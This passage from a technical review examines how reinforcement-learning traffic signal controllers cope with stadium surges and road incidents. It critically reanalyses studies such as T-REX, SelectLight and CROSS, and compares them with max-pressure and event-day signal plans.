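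On a small grid with 1,800 vehicles per hour, the standard network changed phase at about 11 percent of its opportunities, the distributional network at 3 percent and the combined controller at 6 percent. Shi and colleagues found that switching too often led to gridlock, while switching too rarely delayed traffic on busy streets to favor quieter ones.

Even the distributional network chooses actions by their average return. Suppose giving green to phase A always leads to a return of −40, while phase B leads to −30 nine times in ten and −120 otherwise. B has the better average, −39, so the controller picks it. A controller that compared the worst tenth of outcomes would pick A, and the network's quantiles already contain the information needed for that comparison.

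### Penalising the longest delays

A few recent methods put the tail into the objective itself. Adam and Schmidtner (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, trained signals that give priority to buses. To protect other drivers, they added a penalty based on $C$, the average delay of the worst-delayed 10 percent of vehicles other than buses. The part of the reward that covers all traffic is

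$$-\big(d_{\text{all}}+0.25\,\max(0,\;C-120)\big)$$

where $d_{\text{all}}$ is the total delay of all vehicles near the junction, in seconds.

When buses had moderate priority, the worst-delayed tenth of other vehicles waited less than under fixed-time control at all three junctions studied in detail. Their average delay fell from 295 to 165 seconds at the junction in Chicago, from 111 to 89 seconds in Los Angeles, and from 69 to 58 seconds in New York.

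The penalty probably contributed little to the result. Suppose 36 cars each lose 30 seconds and four each lose 200. Their total delay is 1,880 seconds, and the penalty adds only 0.25 × 80 = 20, or about 1 percent. In Los Angeles and New York, the worst-delayed tenth averaged less than 120 seconds even under fixed-time control, so the penalty may seldom have applied. Adam and Schmidtner did not train a controller without it, and the only unfamiliar traffic in their tests had fewer buses.

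Other researchers have judged controllers by how long the worst-served drivers are delayed. *FairSCOSCA* (2026) lists a learned controller from 2020 whose fairness is measured by the longest delay of any vehicle, and one from 2021 whose fairness measures include the 95th percentile of delays.

For event traffic, the worst hours of a year may matter more than the worst outcomes for a single evening. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a general method that minimises the average loss over the worst periods in a system's long-run operation. If each period is an hour of traffic, the worst half percent of a year is about 44 hours, close to the 40 surge hours in the earlier example. Training on this measure could therefore focus on event nights without anyone labelling them, provided those nights are the worst of the year. The method is designed for systems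 with a finite number of states and actions, so engineers would first have to group queue lengths into a manageable number of classes. The simulator would also have to include surges.

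## Training on road incidents that did not bring robustness

Adding disruptions to a simulator does not guarantee that a controller learns to handle them. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues trained signal controllers with and without road incidents, then tested both on new incidents. They concluded that training on incidents did not improve performance, and that controllers trained on ordinary traffic often did better. The study's tables support a weaker conclusion, and incidents differ from surges in important ways. Still, few other experiments test so directly whether training on disruptions is enough to make a controller robust.

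### Blocked lanes on five networks

Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiments in T-REX, a framework they built on the open-source traffic simulator SUMO. They used an artificial four-by-four grid of junctions and four networks from models of two German cities. The Cologne corridor has three signalised junctions, the Cologne region eight, the Ingolstadt corridor seven and the Ingolstadt region 21.

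Each one-hour training episode with incidents has two. T-REX picks the roads at random (in the cities, busy roads are more likely) and blocks anything from one lane to the whole road, for an average of 34.5 minutes. Incidents can start as late as 20 minutes before the episode ends, so about a third outlast it. Drivers approaching a blockage slow to about 8 kilometres per hour. If each car takes up ten metres of road, an open lane beside the blockage then carries only 800 vehicles per hour, so blocking one lane reduces the road's capacity by more than that lane's share.

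Drivers may change route if they learn of an incident from radio bulletins, electronic signs or online sources, or notice a long delay themselves. The probability that they leave their planned route at the next junction depends on how much the best route has changed and how much time it would save. It is under 1 percent with no change and no saving, and about 22 percent if the best next road is completely different and would halve the remaining travel time. Nguyen and colleagues assumed or inferred many of these settings because they had no data on how drivers learn of incidents and respond to them. Rerouting also sends extra traffic to junctions with no blockage of their own.

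The study compares four learned controllers. IDQN gives each junction its own deep Q-network, with detailed inputs for every lane and no information from other junctions. IPPO uses the same arrangement but learns with PPO. MPLight shares one Q-network across all junctions and uses pressure as both its main input and its reward. FMA2C divides the road network into regions, each with a manager that sets goals for the controllers at its junctions. None of the four receives notice of an incident.

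IDQN and MPLight trained for 100 episodes, while IPPO and FMA2C trained for 1,400. Nguyen and colleagues left IPPO out of the zero-shot tests because it had overfitted during training.

### The degradation index

To score the tests, they defined a *Performance Degradation Index*, or PDI:

$$\mathrm{PDI}=\frac{I_{G'}-I_G}{I_G}$$

Here $I_G$ is a controller's average travel time in the conditions it trained on, and $I_{G'}$ is its average travel time in the test. A controller that averages 150 seconds in training and 180 in the test scores 0.2.

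Nguyen and colleagues tested every policy with and without incidents. The table gives average travel times on the grid in seconds, with the PDI in brackets.

| Controller | Trained and tested without incidents | Trained without, tested with | Trained and tested with | Trained with, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDQN | 152 (0.04) | 235 (0.61) | 239 (0.07) | 254 (0.13) |
| MPLight | 159 (−0.01) | 192 (0.20) | 179 (−0.06) | 161 (−0.16) |
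| FMA2C | 247 (0.14) | 269 (0.24) | 252 (0.05) | 249 (0.04) |
| Max-pressure | 161 | 194 | 194 | 161 |

The scores of 0.61, 0.20 and 0.24 for base-trained controllers under incidents include some unavoidable delay, since a blocked road lengthens trips under any signals. Max-pressure gives a rough estimate of that delay because it has no training, so its 20 percent rise in travel time can't come from a mismatch with training traffic. MPLight's travel time rose by the same proportion and FMA2C's by only slightly more. On the grid, only IDQN's travel time clearly rose more than the incidents themselves would explain.

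The index can also make a bad policy look good, because it compares each policy with its own training result. The incident-trained IDQN scored a low 0.13 on ordinary traffic only because it had been slow in training. Its 254 seconds are 67 percent longer than the base-trained IDQN's 152. A high score does not always reflect disruption, either. In the Cologne region, FMA2C scored 0.60 with no incidents in either training or testing.

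The effect of incident training is clearer on ordinary traffic than under incidents. On the grid, both Cologne networks and the Ingolstadt corridor, incident-trained controllers had longer travel times on ordinary traffic than base-trained controllers in 10 of 12 comparisons, though several of the differences were tiny. The Ingolstadt region can't be included because its entries for base-trained controllers on ordinary traffic are copies of the corridor's.

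### Fifteen comparisons under incidents

Comparing a base-trained and an incident-trained controller under the same kind of incident avoids both problems with the index. The table shows how incident training changed travel time in those tests. A plus sign means that travel time was longer with the incident-trained controller.

| Network | IDQN | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | +2% | −7% | −6% |
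| Cologne corridor | +21% | +14% | −20% |
| Cologne region | −4% | +73% | −23% |
| Ingolstadt corridor | −6% | +14% | +10% |
| Ingolstadt region | +59% | +8% | −9% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that base-trained policies generalise better overall, but those policies did better in only 8 of the 15 comparisons. The result depends heavily on the method. Incident training helped FMA2C on four of the five networks but helped MPLight on only one. Two losses, of 73 and 59 percent, account for nearly all of incident training's average disadvantage.

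Many of the differences could be due to chance. Travel times under incidents vary widely between episodes, partly because T-REX never removes stuck vehicles, so gridlock can last until the episode ends. If the spreads in the study are standard deviations over 100 independent episodes, only eight of the fifteen differences are larger than two standard errors. Five of those eight favour incident training, and four of those five are with FMA2C. The results are good evidence that training on incidents doesn't reliably help, but much weaker evidence that it generally does harm.

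### Why exposure may have failed

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the incident-trained policies overfitted. Incidents vary in location, severity and timing, and a controller trained on a limited sample may learn responses that suit only that sample. Controllers trained on ordinary traffic may learn more stable patterns that still work in a moderate disruption.

Some controllers had few incidents to learn from. In 100 episodes with two incidents each, a junction on the grid gets about a dozen on its own approach roads. IDQN trains a separate network for each junction, so each network learns from only that dozen. But MPLight's shared network can learn from all 200 incidents, and FMA2C trained for 14 times as many episodes.

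Overfitting does not seem to be the main problem on the grid, where incident-trained controllers did hardly any better in training than under new incidents (PDI scores of 0.07, −0.06 and 0.05). It is a much better explanation for IDQN in the Cologne corridor, where the score was 0.93.

The way the researchers selected policies may have put incident training at a disadvantage. For each method, they kept the policy with the lowest average travel time over ten consecutive training episodes. This is reasonable when every episode has similar traffic, but when incidents are random, the ten episodes with the lowest average may be those with the mildest incidents, and their policy may be no better than the others.

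Another difficulty, which more training would not remove, is that the same queues can call for opposite responses. Suppose 20 cars are waiting to go east and 8 to go north. Normally the eastbound cars should go first. But if a crash has just closed the road east of the junction, almost none of them can move on a green, so the northbound cars should go first. The counts on the approaches are the same in both cases until the eastbound cars get a green and fail to clear, just as the ten-car queue is the same on ordinary evenings and match nights. Because closures are rare at any one junction, the controller will learn a compromise close to the ordinary response, and the incidents will mostly make the rewards noisier.

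Incidents add considerable noise to travel times. Nguyen and colleagues measure the stability of learning by averaging the squared change in travel time from one training episode to the next. Incidents raised this figure from 7 to 815 for IDQN on the grid, which they interpret as unstable learning. But the expected squared difference between two independent episodes is twice the variance, which comes to about 775 under incidents for max-pressure, a controller that learns nothing. Most of the apparent instability could therefore come from differences in severity between incidents. A learning controller has to distinguish the effect of its own decisions from that variation.

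### A second set of training runs

The same researchers later repeated the comparison on the grid and the Ingolstadt region in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026). They also included CoSLight, in which each junction learns which other junctions to use information from. The table gives average travel times in seconds, first for the policy trained without incidents and then for the one trained with them.

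| Network | IDQN | MPLight | IPPO | FMA2C | CoSLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 204 → 397 | 173 → 169 | 182 → 709 | 222 → 231 | 198 → 235 |
| Ingolstadt region | 451 → 315 | 336 → 366 | 321 → 319 | 348 → 318 | 615 → 474 |

These times are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones because they include time spent waiting to enter the network, and because the simulator now removes most vehicles that have stood still for five minutes. The direction of each change is still informative. On the grid, incident training worsened four of the five methods. On Ingolstadt, it improved three, worsened MPLight and made no measurable difference to IPPO.

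On Ingolstadt, incident training lengthened MPLight's travel time by 9 percent and shortened FMA2C's by 9 percent, almost exactly as before. It had lengthened IDQN's travel time there by 59 percent in the 2025 study, but now shortened it by 30 percent. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so this reversal may reflect chance differences between training runs. For IDQN, those differences could matter as much as whether training includes incidents.

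The new runs also count against the idea that the controllers only needed more incidents in training. IPPO trained for 1,400 episodes and still had the worst result on the grid. Both IPPO and IDQN got worse there during incident training, which looks more like a failure to learn than like overfitting. The newer paper cites a 2026 journal version of the T-REX study and describes its finding more cautiously, saying that the performance of learned controllers under incidents varies with their design and with the incident.

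In the new tests, good performance in mild incidents did not predict good performance in a severe one. Among the five learned controllers, the IDQN trained without incidents was the fastest in three of the five main grid scenarios, averaging between 149 and 156 seconds. In the worst scenario, one road was closed and another had two of its three lanes blocked, both until the end of the hour. The same IDQN averaged 573 seconds in that scenario, the longest of any controller, compared with 349 for a fixed-time plan. A city that tested only the three milder scenarios might well have picked the controller that performed worst in the severe one.

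According to the 2025 study, training on incidents does not help "without explicit incident-awareness", but no controller in that study received information about incidents. Nguyen and colleagues have partly tested whether such information helps, using a different kind of controller that plans ahead with a learned traffic model and normally receives the location of each incident and the lanes it blocks. Withholding that information lengthened travel time by only about 2 seconds on the grid and made no clear difference on Ingolstadt. A controller that measures the queues and makes a new plan every ten seconds may not need information about what is blocking them. The effect of incident information on a fixed policy such as IDQN remains untested.

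### Learning while the road is blocked

If advance training on incidents is unreliable, a controller could instead keep learning after a disruption starts. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained controllers on ordinary traffic, then continued training them on episodes with incidents.

On the grid, IDQN's travel time jumped from about 150 seconds to nearly 400, then fell gradually but stayed very uneven. MPLight's travel time rose by about 60 seconds and FMA2C's by about 25, and both controllers then became less stable as training went on. On the Ingolstadt region, FMA2C did worse at first but kept improving and settled at about 303 seconds, compared with an average of 334 for a greedy rule that serves the phase with the most approaching vehicles. IDQN's results there fluctuated without a clear recovery, and MPLight, which had not settled even on ordinary traffic, got worse.

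Continued learning may itself have worsened performance on the grid. With learning switched off, the base-trained IDQN averaged 235 seconds under incidents, far below the peak of nearly 400 during continued learning. That peak is an average over only five episodes and may include some severe incidents, but chance alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Large errors in the Q-values lead to large updates, which can change choices the network had been getting right. Any random exploration also adds bad decisions when the roads have little capacity to absorb them.

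On a real street, this kind of adaptation would also take far too long. FMA2C continued training for 1,400 one-hour episodes, or 58 days of continuous traffic, with two incidents every hour that each lasted about 207 decisions on average. A junction with forty surge hours a year would take two and a half years to provide the 100 hours that IDQN and MPLight had, and 35 years to provide 1,400.

When the road reopens, the adapted policy has to control ordinary traffic again, and the incident-trained IDQN did this badly on the grid. Engineers could keep a copy of the original policy and restore it afterwards, which would protect traffic on later days but not the drivers who were on the road while the controller was learning.

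### How far the result applies to surges

Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) did find that training controllers on a surge and on an incident helped. Repetition probably explains much of the difference from T-REX. Their incident blocked the same approach for two hours in every episode, so the controller could learn one response and reuse it, whereas T-REX moves its incidents to new places each time. If repetition is the reason, incident training fails less because the disruptions are incidents than because they rarely repeat.

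A stadium crowd is much closer to the repeated case. It leaves from the same car parks, usually by the same roads, and engineers know roughly when. They can't predict which lane the next crash will block, but they can include hundreds of versions of a surge that will occur in the training set.

The right response to a surge is also easier to infer from queues than the right response to an incident. A surge adds vehicles, and giving more green to the approach where they are waiting is usually right, as long as the road beyond is clear. An incident removes capacity, so a green light may help the longest queue least, and a lane between a blockage and the stop line can look empty even though many drivers want to use it.

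However, detectors can count a surge only if they cover the queue. In the Ingolstadt region, half of the lanes at the stop line are at most 24 metres long, and the standard measurements do not cover the road behind them. Under max-pressure control, 47 percent of stopped vehicles were on that unmeasured road. A surge there could look like an incident to the controller, since both would leave short queues inside the measured area and a long one outside it.

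The offset controller of Diaz and colleagues, which handled a midday surge well, had not trained on blocked lanes either. In midday tests with lanes blocked, its delays varied more than those under the city's plan and were mostly lower, though sometimes higher. In the morning peak, it had no significant advantage in the surge but still coped with blocked lanes. The researchers were surprised that it adapted to the blocked roads, where few cars were moving and many were standing. A surge tends to bring high flow as well as long queues, so a controller that receives both measurements has some chance of telling a surge from a blockage.

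Some lessons from the incident experiments apply to surges. Training on surges of many sizes and directions could cause similar problems if the controller's inputs don't distinguish them early enough. Training on disruptions may also worsen performance on ordinary days, as it did for IDQN on the grid. The results of Kwesiga and colleagues suggest that a surge-trained controller still needs tests on demand held out of training.

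Another option is to change the reward. AlphaGalileo's *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption* describes a controller whose reward includes the gap between the network's performance during a disruption and its normal performance, added up over time. A 20 percent loss for an hour counts the same as a 40 percent loss for half an hour, so the reward favours shortening a disruption as well as limiting its severity. The simulated travellers also change their departure times in response to earlier trips. Such a reward would suit surges too, but the gap would still include delay that no signal could prevent.

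On an event night, a crash on one of two roads out of a stadium can remove capacity just as demand peaks and send drivers to the other road. Training on surges alone would not prepare a controller for this, and the T-REX results suggest that adding random crashes to the training would not reliably prepare it either.

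## Controllers built on a traffic model or rule, and event-day practice

Engineers who cannot train a controller on every possible surge can leave fewer decisions to the learned policy. A traffic model or simple rule can calculate suitable signal timings from current queues, and the policy can choose among them or hand over control when a crowd arrives.

### Choosing among computed signal plans

*SelectLight*, from August 2026, combines a traffic model with a learned policy. Devices at the stop lines identify each vehicle and record when it passes. A traffic model uses these records to predict arrivals at every junction for the next two minutes. Every five seconds, each junction's software then goes through these steps:

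1. It searches through possible timings for the next two minutes. The phases keep a fixed order, and each green lasts between 10 and 80 seconds.
2. For each plan, it predicts the total time cars will spend queueing, the worst build-up of queues, and the number of stops.
3. It drops any plan that another plan beats on one of these measures and at least matches on the others. It keeps up to 25 of the remaining plans.
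4. A network trained with PPO picks one of them.
5. The signal follows that plan for five seconds, and the process starts again.

Suppose three plans have the same worst queue. Plan A has 900 vehicle-seconds of queueing and 60 stops, plan B has 1,000 and 45, and plan C has 1,050 and 50. B has less queueing and fewer stops than C, so C is ruled out and the network selects either A or B.

A controller that picks phases directly has to learn from experience what a green light does to a queue of 60 cars. In this system, the traffic model calculates the effect from the queue and the saturation flow, so that step requires no extrapolation, even for a queue longer than any in training. The network may still choose badly in an unfamiliar state, but only from plans that the model rates as competitive on at least one measure.

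### Six changes in demand

The researchers tested the system on a simulated network of 28 junctions in Lianyungang, China. They trained policies at a base demand of 6,350 vehicles per hour and at 1.5 and 2.0 times that level, then ran each policy at the other two levels without further training.

They did the same with two controllers that directly decide every five seconds whether to keep the current green or move to the next phase. One is IPPO, the PPO method from the incident experiments. The other, GAT-IPPO, also passes information between neighbouring junctions.

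The main measure is the *average cumulative queue*, or ACQ:

$$\mathrm{ACQ}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal V}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{m\in\mathcal M_i} Q_{i,m}(k)$$

Here $Q_{i,m}(k)$ is the number of stopped vehicles in lane $m$ at junction $i$ during second $k$, $\mathcal M_i$ is the set of lanes entering that junction, $\mathcal V$ is the set of junctions, and $K$ is the length of the test in seconds. Twelve vehicles that stand still for 50 seconds add 600 to a junction's total. Since each test lasts 3,600 seconds, dividing the ACQ by 3,600 gives the average number of vehicles stopped at a junction at any moment.

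The table shows how much higher each method's ACQ was than when the same method was trained at the test level. The percentages come from averages over eight simulations.

| Trained at | Tested at | SelectLight | GAT-IPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 9.7% | 26.2% | 67.1% |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.4% | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 9.3% | 10.4% |
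| 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.3% | 5.2% | 7.7% |

SelectLight had the smallest loss in every direction, but the differences were small except when demand doubled. They may have grown then because the busiest junction ran out of capacity. At base demand, that junction used about 63 percent of its capacity. If that share grows in proportion to traffic, it reaches 95 percent at scale 1.5 and 127 percent at 2.0, so only the doubled demand overloads the junction.

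Training at a demand factor of 1.5 cut IPPO's loss at a factor of 2.0 from 67 to 6 percent. A moderate increase in training demand therefore gave most of the benefit of training on the full surge, at least when every flow grew by the same factor.

Average travel time understates the failure because it covers only completed trips. Under doubled demand, base-trained IPPO's average was only 15 percent longer than that of IPPO trained at that demand, but base-trained IPPO completed about 560 fewer trips in the hour. Its ACQ also varied over four times as much between simulations. The researchers apparently trained one policy per method at each demand level, so this spread reflects chance in the traffic, not differences between training runs.

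### How much the learning adds

The next table gives the average number of stopped cars per junction under doubled demand. Two of the controllers use SelectLight's traffic model without learning. One always minimises predicted queueing delay, and the other uses a fixed compromise among the three measures.

| Controller | Trained at base demand | Trained at doubled demand | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
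| SelectLight | 9.2 | 8.4 | |
| GAT-IPPO | 11.2 | 8.9 | |
| IPPO | 15.4 | 9.2 | |
| Model, minimum delay | | | 9.6 |
| Actuated | | | 10.7 |
| Model, fixed compromise | | | 11.1 |
| Max-pressure | | | 14.4 |

At doubled demand, SelectLight trained on base demand did about as well as IPPO trained on the doubled demand. The two controllers that choose phases directly and were trained on base demand did worse than actuated control, although they had beaten it at base demand.

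Most of SelectLight's robustness seems to come from the traffic model. A controller that minimised predicted delay without any learning left only 4 percent more stopped cars than base-trained SelectLight. A city worried about surges could get most of the benefit from the model alone and would have one fewer component to test.

SelectLight also had better information in the comparison, since it received predicted arrivals as well as current detector readings, while IPPO and GAT-IPPO received only the readings. Some of the difference under doubled demand may therefore come from the predictions rather than from limiting what the policy learns. All the controllers had the same limits on green times and the same phase order, so those safeguards can't explain the difference.

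A stadium crowd would be a harder test for the traffic model than doubling every flow, because it would change the share of drivers making each turn, which the model assumes is fixed. Suppose 20 of every 100 cars at a junction normally turn towards the motorway, but 70 do so after a match. The model would expect 50 too few cars on that road and 50 too many elsewhere. The system corrects its count when a device identifies a car at the next junction, or when a lane that should contain a queue stays empty. These corrections do not update the usual turning shares, so the same error recurs with the next group of cars. The paper lists demand that changes over time as future work.

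### Max-pressure in unfamiliar traffic

Max-pressure is robust to distribution shift because it isn't trained on any distribution. It subtracts one queue from another in the same way whether the queue has 6 cars or 600. Its mistakes also tend to correct themselves, because an unserved queue keeps growing until its phase has the highest pressure, as long as the road downstream has space.

*CROSS* compares the rule with three learned controllers on roads and traffic that were not in their training. The researchers trained them on artificial road networks and then ran them, unchanged, on five sets of recorded traffic from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. GESA and Unicorn are earlier methods for training one policy on many kinds of junction. The table gives the average delay, in seconds, of completed trips.

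| Traffic | Fixed-time | Max-pressure | GESA | Unicorn | CROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 170 | 26 | 77 | 313 | 53 |
| Jinan 2 | 91 | 19 | 47 | 218 | 45 |
| Jinan 3 | 139 | 21 | 62 | 254 | 48 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 227 | 12 | 58 | 122 | 38 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 200 | 21 | 60 | 197 | 56 |

Max-pressure had the least delay in all five cases. CROSS, the best learned controller in each, had two to three times as much. Unicorn had less than half the delay of fixed-time control on all three training networks but did worse than fixed-time control in Jinan. Nobody trained these controllers on the recorded traffic for comparison, and the road layouts changed along with the demand, so the gap does not isolate the harm from unfamiliar demand.

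Max-pressure did badly on the most surge-like traffic in the study, on an artificial grid where arrivals averaged 122 vehicles per minute but peaked at 752. Its average delay there was 570 seconds, compared with 404 for fixed-time control and 152 for CROSS, which had trained on that traffic. Frequent switching may be part of the reason. Each green lasted ten seconds and each change added a three-second yellow, so a controller that changed phase after every green would spend 23 percent of its time on yellow.

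Max-pressure also had the longest queues at every demand level in the SelectLight study. It updated only every 15 seconds, while the other controllers could respond within five, which may have put it at a disadvantage. When demand doubled, its ACQ grew by a factor of 3.2, compared with 3.1 for SelectLight retrained at the higher level and 4.7 for base-trained IPPO. Max-pressure's poor result therefore came from its general performance on that network rather than from unfamiliar demand.

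*LightSim* (2026) compared five controllers on six simulated city networks. Max-pressure served the most traffic in four of them, a coordinated green wave did best in Shanghai, and another simple rule did best in San Francisco. The full rankings had little in common between cities, so engineers should test a backup rule on their own roads before relying on it.

Max-pressure also depends on measuring queues. When the queues on two approaches both extend beyond the detectors, the rule may give them equal green time even if one queue is far longer. Al Rafi and colleagues tested shorter detectors at one simulated junction. Average travel time under a learned controller rose from 164 seconds with 100-metre detectors to 340 seconds with 10-metre ones. Max-pressure averaged 149 seconds at every length, but the identical results suggest that the shorter detection ranges were never applied to it.

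### A second opinion on each phase

A backup can also check a learned controller's decisions one at a time, as ReasonLight does. A vision-language model describes camera images of each approach in writing. A language model also puts the sensor readings into words, then keeps or replaces the phase the controller proposed. If the language model doesn't choose an available phase after several attempts, the signal uses the controller's proposal.

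Pang and colleagues trained the underlying controller only on routine traffic. They tested the system with emergency vehicles at junctions in Hong Kong and Massy, France, and with a temporary restriction that blocked one approach in Hong Kong for 50 seconds. The learned controller could measure the growing queue on the blocked approach but had no information that the cars there could not move. The cameras supplied that information, and average waiting time fell from 20.5 to 16.7 seconds. In the emergency-vehicle tests, ordinary drivers waited slightly longer on average, with waits rising from 11.5 to 12.7 seconds in Hong Kong and from 10.8 to 12.9 in Massy.

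The tests did not include a crowd. A camera pointed at a stadium gate could give several minutes' warning, which queue counts do not, but the language model would still have to estimate how much green time the crowd needs. If the model gives an invalid answer, a safeguard returns control to the policy that may be failing, so it offers little protection in a surge. Each decision takes about four seconds, which is fast enough for a signal that needs one every ten seconds.

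### Plans, cones and police officers

Transport agencies know about a planned event beforehand, which gives them an advantage over a controller that receives only queue lengths. The Federal Highway Administration defines a planned special event partly by its scheduled time, place and duration. Its checklist for traffic managers recommends signal timing plans for a range of scenarios, including plans that favor the major street and plans that favor the minor one.

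The Federal Highway Administration also recommends traffic officers, cones that guide cars into a fixed lane, and road closures that leave fewer conflicting streams at the junction. Removing a stream can add a lot of capacity. Suppose a left-turn phase has 10 seconds of green and 4 seconds of lost time in a 90-second cycle. Banning the turn for the night frees 14 seconds, enough for another 280 vehicles per hour in each lane that gets the time. No signal controller could add that capacity by rearranging the greens if it still had to serve the turn.

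During the 2026 World Cup, cities combined advance plans with live control. Texas A&M Stories' *Inside Houston's real-time strategy for managing World Cup traffic* (2026) reports that Houston's largest traffic surges came after matches. An adaptive system changed signal timings near the stadium, and staff in a command centre followed speeds, volumes and incidents on a shared dashboard. TxDOT's *Adaptive Signal Operations Using Crowdsourced Speed Data* (2024) describes an earlier Houston project that used live speed data to change signal timing patterns along a freeway frontage road.

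Houston's traffic was more manageable than the worst projections had suggested. An engineer involved credits this partly to planning and live monitoring, but the projections are a weak baseline because they may have been too pessimistic.

In Atlanta, operators could change green and pedestrian times remotely, according to WSB-TV's *Command centers monitoring traffic, making changes in real time* (2026). The city's transport commissioner said AI was also changing the signals, but the broadcaster gives no details of the method and reports no measured effect.

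A stadium may need more than one signal plan. NoTraffic's *Houston Tackles Stadium Traffic* (2026), a case study by a company that sells signal optimisation, notes that events at the same stadium can differ in routes, arrival times and driver behavior. The company extended its system to ten signals near the stadium before the tournament.

### When to switch to an event plan

A city could use a learned controller on ordinary evenings and switch to an event plan when the crowd leaves. The effect of switching at the wrong time is easy to estimate for the quieter version of the stadium junction, where the ordinary plan gives the stadium lane 0.30 of the cycle and the other phases 0.60. If the event plan reverses these shares and starts on time, the stadium lane has no standing queue.

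In the false-switch case, the event plan comes on during the evening peak when there is no match. Vehicles arrive at the other phases at 810 per hour (treated as one lane), but the plan can serve only 540. The queue grows by 270 vehicles per hour and shrinks at the same rate once the ordinary plan returns. The table gives the extra delay in vehicle-hours.

| Length of the error | Event plan starts late | Event plan runs by mistake |
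|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 11 | 2 |
| 15 minutes | 80 | 17 |
| 30 minutes | 189 | 68 |
| 60 minutes | 386 | 270 |

Switching late adds more delay than switching early in every row, so it makes sense to switch a little early. If an automatic trigger made the switch 15 minutes sooner on each of 40 event nights, it would save about 3,200 vehicle-hours a year. Roughly 190 false alarms of 15 minutes each would cancel that saving, which is more than one every two ordinary evenings.

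The simplest way to trigger an event plan is by the clock, but fans at the New Mexico game at Kyle Field began to leave after the third quarter, so a plan timed for the final whistle would have started late. A trigger based on vehicle counts can respond when the crowd actually leaves. The stadium lane averages 33 arrivals in five minutes on an ordinary evening and 83 in the surge. If cars arrive independently, a threshold of 55 would produce a false alarm in only about one in 2,800 ordinary intervals, and surge counts would almost always reach it. Real traffic arrives in bunches, so false alarms would be more common, but five or ten minutes should usually be enough to recognise a surge this large.

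The counter must, however, be far enough back that the queue doesn't cover it, because it would then measure how fast cars leave, not how fast they arrive. Under the ordinary plan the lane serves 540 vehicles per hour, or 45 in five minutes, so the count would stay below 55 however many cars were waiting. The queue grows by about 38 cars in the first five minutes, to a length of about 270 metres. A counter at the car park exit would avoid this problem if the queue doesn't reach it.

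The event schedule and the traffic count work better together than separately. For example, the schedule could activate the count-based trigger from the third quarter of a game, with a lower threshold than would be sensible on an ordinary night. An operator could confirm the switch from camera images.

Engineers also need a rule for ending the event plan. If the plan starts 30 minutes late, 190 cars are still waiting when the surge hour ends. That queue clears in 17 minutes under the event plan, compared with 81 minutes under the ordinary plan. Engineers should keep the event plan running until the queue has gone, even if arrivals returned to normal earlier. The same applies when control returns to a learned policy, which may never have been trained on a queue that long.

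### Trials on real streets

Song and colleagues list unexpected demand first among the remaining obstacles to using learned controllers on real roads. No published field trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how a controller trained by reinforcement learning performed on an event night. The World Cup accounts describe adaptive signals and unspecified AI, but they don't explain the training method or compare the results with those of other signals.

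The closest real-world system to SelectLight may be one at a busy junction in San Anselmo, California. Sensors track cars, bicycles, buses and pedestrians, and the software runs up to ten short traffic simulations a second and picks the best of the allowed signal plans. The system began operating in August 2025 and cut time spent in traffic there by about 30 percent, according to USDOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). The summary does not say that the system uses reinforcement learning and reports nothing about events.

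*Traffic-R1* does involve reinforcement learning. It is a three-billion-parameter language model, trained partly in a simulated traffic environment, that now manages signals affecting more than 55,000 drivers a day. Average queues fell by more than 5 percent. The researchers also tested it on unfamiliar incidents in simulation, but the results from real streets cover everyday operation.

A trial on event nights would need a large sample because crowds at the same stadium vary widely. Suppose a city alternated between a learned controller and its event plan over 40 comparable events, and the standard deviation of total delay across nights was 30 percent of the mean. With 20 nights each, the trial would reliably detect only differences of about 27 percent or more. Rare failures would be even harder to detect. If the learned controller failed badly on one event night in twenty, there would be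 a 36 percent chance of no such failures in its 20 nights.
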